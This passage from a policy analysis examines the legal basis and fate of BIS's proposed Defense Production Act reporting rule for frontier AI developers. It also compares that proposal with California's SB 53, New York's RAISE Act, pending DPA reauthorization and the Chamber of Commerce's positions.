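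Bullock acknowledged that this was new but found nothing in the DPA to prohibit it. Section 705 supports that view because it allows the President to require reports "by regulation" and sets no limit on how often. BIS could also reasonably argue that a single study of such a fast-moving industry would soon be out of date.

The novelty matters more under the major questions doctrine, because courts consider whether an agency has claimed similar powers before. They also consider economic significance, and the case against BIS looks weak on that factor. At the assumed rate of $300 an hour, the work BIS estimated would cost the whole industry $1.5 million a year. Mehra argued that the true costs might be significant, partly because compliance could delay products, but gave no figure. The doctrine would have been a much more serious obstacle if BIS had later tried to use section 705 to impose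 safety standards, which the rule did not contain.

BIS's open-ended questions were probably easier to challenge than regular reporting itself. Section 705 requires the government to define the "scope and purpose" of an inquiry before using its power, and to confirm that adequate data are not already available from another responsible agency. BIS's regulations repeat both conditions. BIS could have defined the scope of each questionnaire before sending it, but the draft did not explain how it would do so. A company could therefore have accepted BIS's general authority and still objected to particular questions.

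### Who could have sued

Bullock thought a lawsuit was unlikely. It would probably have to come from one of the AI developers covered by the rule, and none of those that commented on it objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Groups such as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation would have struggled to show that the rule harmed them, which federal courts require of anyone who sues.

This argument concerns the chance of a lawsuit, not whether the rule was lawful, and it leaves out some routes to court. A trade association can sue on behalf of a member that a rule affects, so the Chamber might have been able to sue if one of its members was above the thresholds. A company could also have refused to answer. BIS would then have had to issue a subpoena and, if the company still refused, ask a federal court to enforce it. The company could have disputed BIS's authority in that proceeding.

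The Chamber did not explain why it didn't address the subject, so any explanation is a guess. Its affected members may not have wanted a dispute. The leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, and a lawsuit over modest paperwork could have damaged their relations with the department that controls exports of advanced technology. The Chamber may also have seen little need to repeat an argument that the Americans for Prosperity Foundation had submitted four days earlier.

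## After the order was revoked: the proposal and the Chamber's position, 2025 to 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, 101 days after the comment period closed. BIS had not adopted the rule by then and does not appear to have published a final rule or a notice of withdrawal since. AGORA, the Emerging Technology Observatory's database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Its entry is based on a copy from November 15, 2024, so it does not show whether BIS later formally withdrew the proposal.

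Whether the agency withdraws the proposed rule or just stops working on it matters little to companies, because a proposed rule binds nobody. It might matter more to a later administration, because BIS could try to finish the old proposal instead of starting again. But BIS would have to rely on comments from 2024 and rewrite a draft that cites a revoked order.

There is no evidence that the Chamber's letter contributed to this outcome. The Chamber had asked BIS to change the rule, not to drop it. The Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's AI order in its July 2024 platform, two months before BIS published its proposal. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his new term, along with other Biden administration actions, according to Digital Policy Alert. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order,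 and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI.

### What the revocation left in place

The proposed rule cited three sources of authority: the Defense Production Act, Executive Order 13603 and Executive Order 14110. President Obama issued Executive Order 13603 in 2012 to delegate many of the Act's powers to government departments. Trump revoked only Executive Order 14110. A president can't amend a statute, so section 705 of the Act stayed as it was.

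BIS was no longer instructed to collect the reports, but section 705 still permitted it to ask for information. It could have chosen to survey AI developers, though the same arguments about its authority would have applied.

BIS has continued to survey other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, would survey about 500 manufacturers. The agencies wanted to know what was holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in defense supply. The announcement's summary does not mention section 705, but BIS normally uses that section as its authority to survey defense-relevant industries.

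The administration has also used other parts of the DPA freely. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has paid for coal plants, power lines and, in October 2026, $42 million of work on a natural gas pipeline. Even critics of the AI reports regarded payments for new capacity as a normal use of the law, so the payments are little evidence of whether the administration would accept a broad reading of section 705.

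### A power that Congress keeps renewing for months at a time

Most of the DPA's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the four provisions that don't expire, and section 705 is not among them. Since September 2025, Congress has renewed the law only for short periods:

| Action by Congress | Expiry date of most DPA powers |
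|---|---|
| Earlier law | September 30, 2025 |
| No renewal in October 2025 | Powers lapsed until November |
| Extension in November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Annual defense act, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding act, September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The last date comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August 2. The stopgap became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The text the House took up, printed in the Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027* (2026), still had a division with the draft's title, so the DPA extension probably survived. If it did, section 705 will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again.

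These dates would have caused trouble for a permanent reporting rule, because its October 15, 2025, notification date fell during the lapse. A company such as Larch Models, the invented developer, could have argued that BIS had no power to demand its notification that day, and the draft regulation had no provision for a lapse. Another lapse in December 2026 could raise the same problem for the January 15, 2027, notification date. One-off surveys are less vulnerable to this problem because BIS can wait for a renewal before sending its questions.

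### The bill to rewrite the Defense Production Act

Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, on February 25 with cosponsors from both parties. The bill would extend the law's expiring powers to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 on March 4, according to wtfvote.us' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and sent it to the full House in April. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) found no matching Senate bill as of August 13. In June, Davidson also offered the text as an addition to the annual defense bill in an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), filed with the House Rules Committee.

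The bill as introduced mentions AI only in a list of fields for a new Emerging Technology Subcommittee to consider, according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation. The subcommittee would study how government and industry could use new technologies in national defense. It would not collect reports from developers, and the bill contains no limit on AI reporting.

But the bill would change section 705 itself, which it renumbers as section 305. The committee's version, in Bill Sponsor's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would make several changes that matter for any future AI rule:

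- **A narrower power.** The bill would delete "or appropriate, in his discretion" from the standard for requesting information, leaving only "necessary". For industry studies, it would allow the government to obtain only information "essential" to performing them.
- **Higher fines.** The maximum fine for refusing to provide information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. So would the maximum fine for an official who unlawfully discloses it.
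- **No sensitive personal data.** The government could not use the power to obtain personal information whose loss or disclosure could substantially harm someone.
- **One court for lawsuits.** Anyone bringing a civil action against the use of the DPA would have to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

The first change matters most because defenders of the AI reports had relied heavily on the President's discretion. Without it, BIS would have to show that it needed each kind of information, and a court would have less reason to defer to its judgment. BIS could probably still ask how many companies can train large models, since it can't assess the industry without knowing that. Its open-ended request for "other information" about safety and reliability would be harder to defend.

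The higher fines would make little difference to companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. The larger penalty for disclosure would slightly strengthen the confidentiality that the Chamber requested in 2024. The ban on sensitive personal data would not affect most of BIS's proposed questions, because they concerned models and security measures. It might restrict questions about individual employees, such as those with access to a model's weights.

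### How many companies the rule would cover now

Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above the training threshold by the start of 2027 is not directly comparable with BIS's 2024 estimate that zero to 15 companies would have to report. The projection counts models worldwide, including those already trained, and one company can train several, so the number of American companies might still be within BIS's range. Each of those companies would probably have more to report than BIS expected in 2024.

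At least one site is now also far above the cluster threshold. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. The roughly 101,000 H100 chips that reach the threshold at 16-bit precision would draw about 141 megawatts, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and network. Colossus 2 has more than six times that much power, and newer chips do more calculations per watt. Its owner could have stayed below the threshold only by dividing the site into many separate clusters without fast links between them, which would defeat much of the purpose of building it.

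Power figures don't give an exact count of clusters, because the rule's test depended on how a company connected its machines. Outsiders can estimate a building's electricity supply from permits and satellite images, but they can't easily see its internal network. This was one reason for the government to ask companies directly.

### State laws that took a different approach

States have since adopted their own reporting requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The table compares the reports to government that these laws require with those that BIS proposed.

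| | BIS proposal | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above the thresholds, under way or planned within six months | A critical safety incident involving a model above 10^26 operations; for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, also assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally | A critical safety incident at a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue |
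| Timing | Every quarter, with detailed answers due within 30 days of BIS's questions | 15 days for an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury; every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, for risk assessments | 72 hours |
| Recipient | BIS | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | New York's Department of Financial Services |
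| Confidentiality | All information confidential under the DPA | Reports exempt from the state's public records law; safety frameworks public, with redactions | Safety frameworks public, with redactions |

BIS wanted to know about large training runs in advance, while the states mostly require companies to publish how they manage serious risks and to tell the government when something goes wrong. A developer can therefore plan and carry out a run of 10^26 operations without notifying California beforehand. Neither state requires reports on computing clusters, so a cloud provider that trains no models of its own has nothing to report under these laws.

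California's SB 53 most resembles the BIS proposal in requiring regular summaries of the risks from a developer's own use of its models inside the company, sometimes before the public can use them. The default interval is three months, the same one the Chamber had opposed, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing. BIS could have offered similar flexibility.

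California also answered two questions that commenters had raised about the federal rule. SB 53 counts the computing power used in later fine-tuning together with that used in initial training. It also exempts incident reports and risk summaries from public records requests, so companies don't have to rely on an agency's promise of confidentiality.

The proposed BIS rule would not have replaced these laws even if BIS had adopted it. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal requirement in place of its own incident reports only if the federal requirement is at least substantially equivalent, and BIS had not proposed to require incident reports. In December 2025, however, President Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override the state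 laws.

### The Chamber's testimony in October 2026

The Chamber returned to AI reporting on October 26, 2026, when it published its written testimony to the New York City Council about ten bills. Tomkowitz (2026) wrote the testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, on behalf of the Chamber Technology Engagement Center, which had also sent the 2024 letter to Secretary Raimondo. The testimony is only partly comparable with that letter because the bills covered much more than frontier models, including chatbots, AI advertisements and deepfakes.

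Tomkowitz argued that the Council should consider whether it needed the bills, because New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act. This argument is strongest against requiring frontier developers to report incidents to the city, because they will soon have to report them to the state. It is weaker against the bills on chatbots and deepfakes, since RAISE deals with the most serious risks from the largest developers' models. The Chamber cited RAISE as a reason to avoid another layer of rules, but did not endorse it.

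The Chamber wrote that deadlines for incident reports should leave "adequate time to verify facts and assess materiality", or whether an incident is important enough to report. It did not propose a number of days, so its comments were less specific for the Council than they had been for BIS in 2024, when it named the interval it wanted. The request also fits poorly with the Chamber's reliance on RAISE, whose 72-hour deadline leaves much less time for checking than California's 15 days.

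A legislature could set a short deadline and still get a reliable report by requiring a brief first notice within 72 hours and a fuller account after the company has investigated. The government would get an early warning, and the company would have time to establish what had happened. The Chamber did not discuss this option.

The Chamber's complaint about unclear rules was close to the one it had made in 2024. Tomkowitz objected that several bills would require companies to meet standards the city had not yet written, so businesses could not estimate what compliance would involve. The Chamber had likewise wanted BIS to settle the details first, because BIS planned to send its detailed instructions only after a company notified it of a training run or cluster.

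The Chamber objected most firmly to a bill that would require outside validation before a company could market, sell or deploy an AI system. It warned that this requirement could become a pre-release approval system and would cover widely used, low-risk products. It wanted the city to limit such duties to clearly defined high-risk uses and to replace mandatory approval with "a risk-based assessment and documentation framework". This is consistent with its cooperative response to the BIS proposal, which involved reports but no approval. The Chamber also opposed private lawsuits under the bills and bounties for whistleblowers, although it supported protecting employees and contractors who report genuine public safety concerns in good faith.

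The Chamber urged the city to coordinate with state and federal efforts so that companies would not face conflicting duties. It cited its own report, which found that a majority of small businesses in New York were worried about a patchwork of state AI and privacy laws. This is weak evidence about frontier reporting, because the RAISE Act's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It may be a good reason to be careful with rules on chatbots or customer service software, which small firms use.
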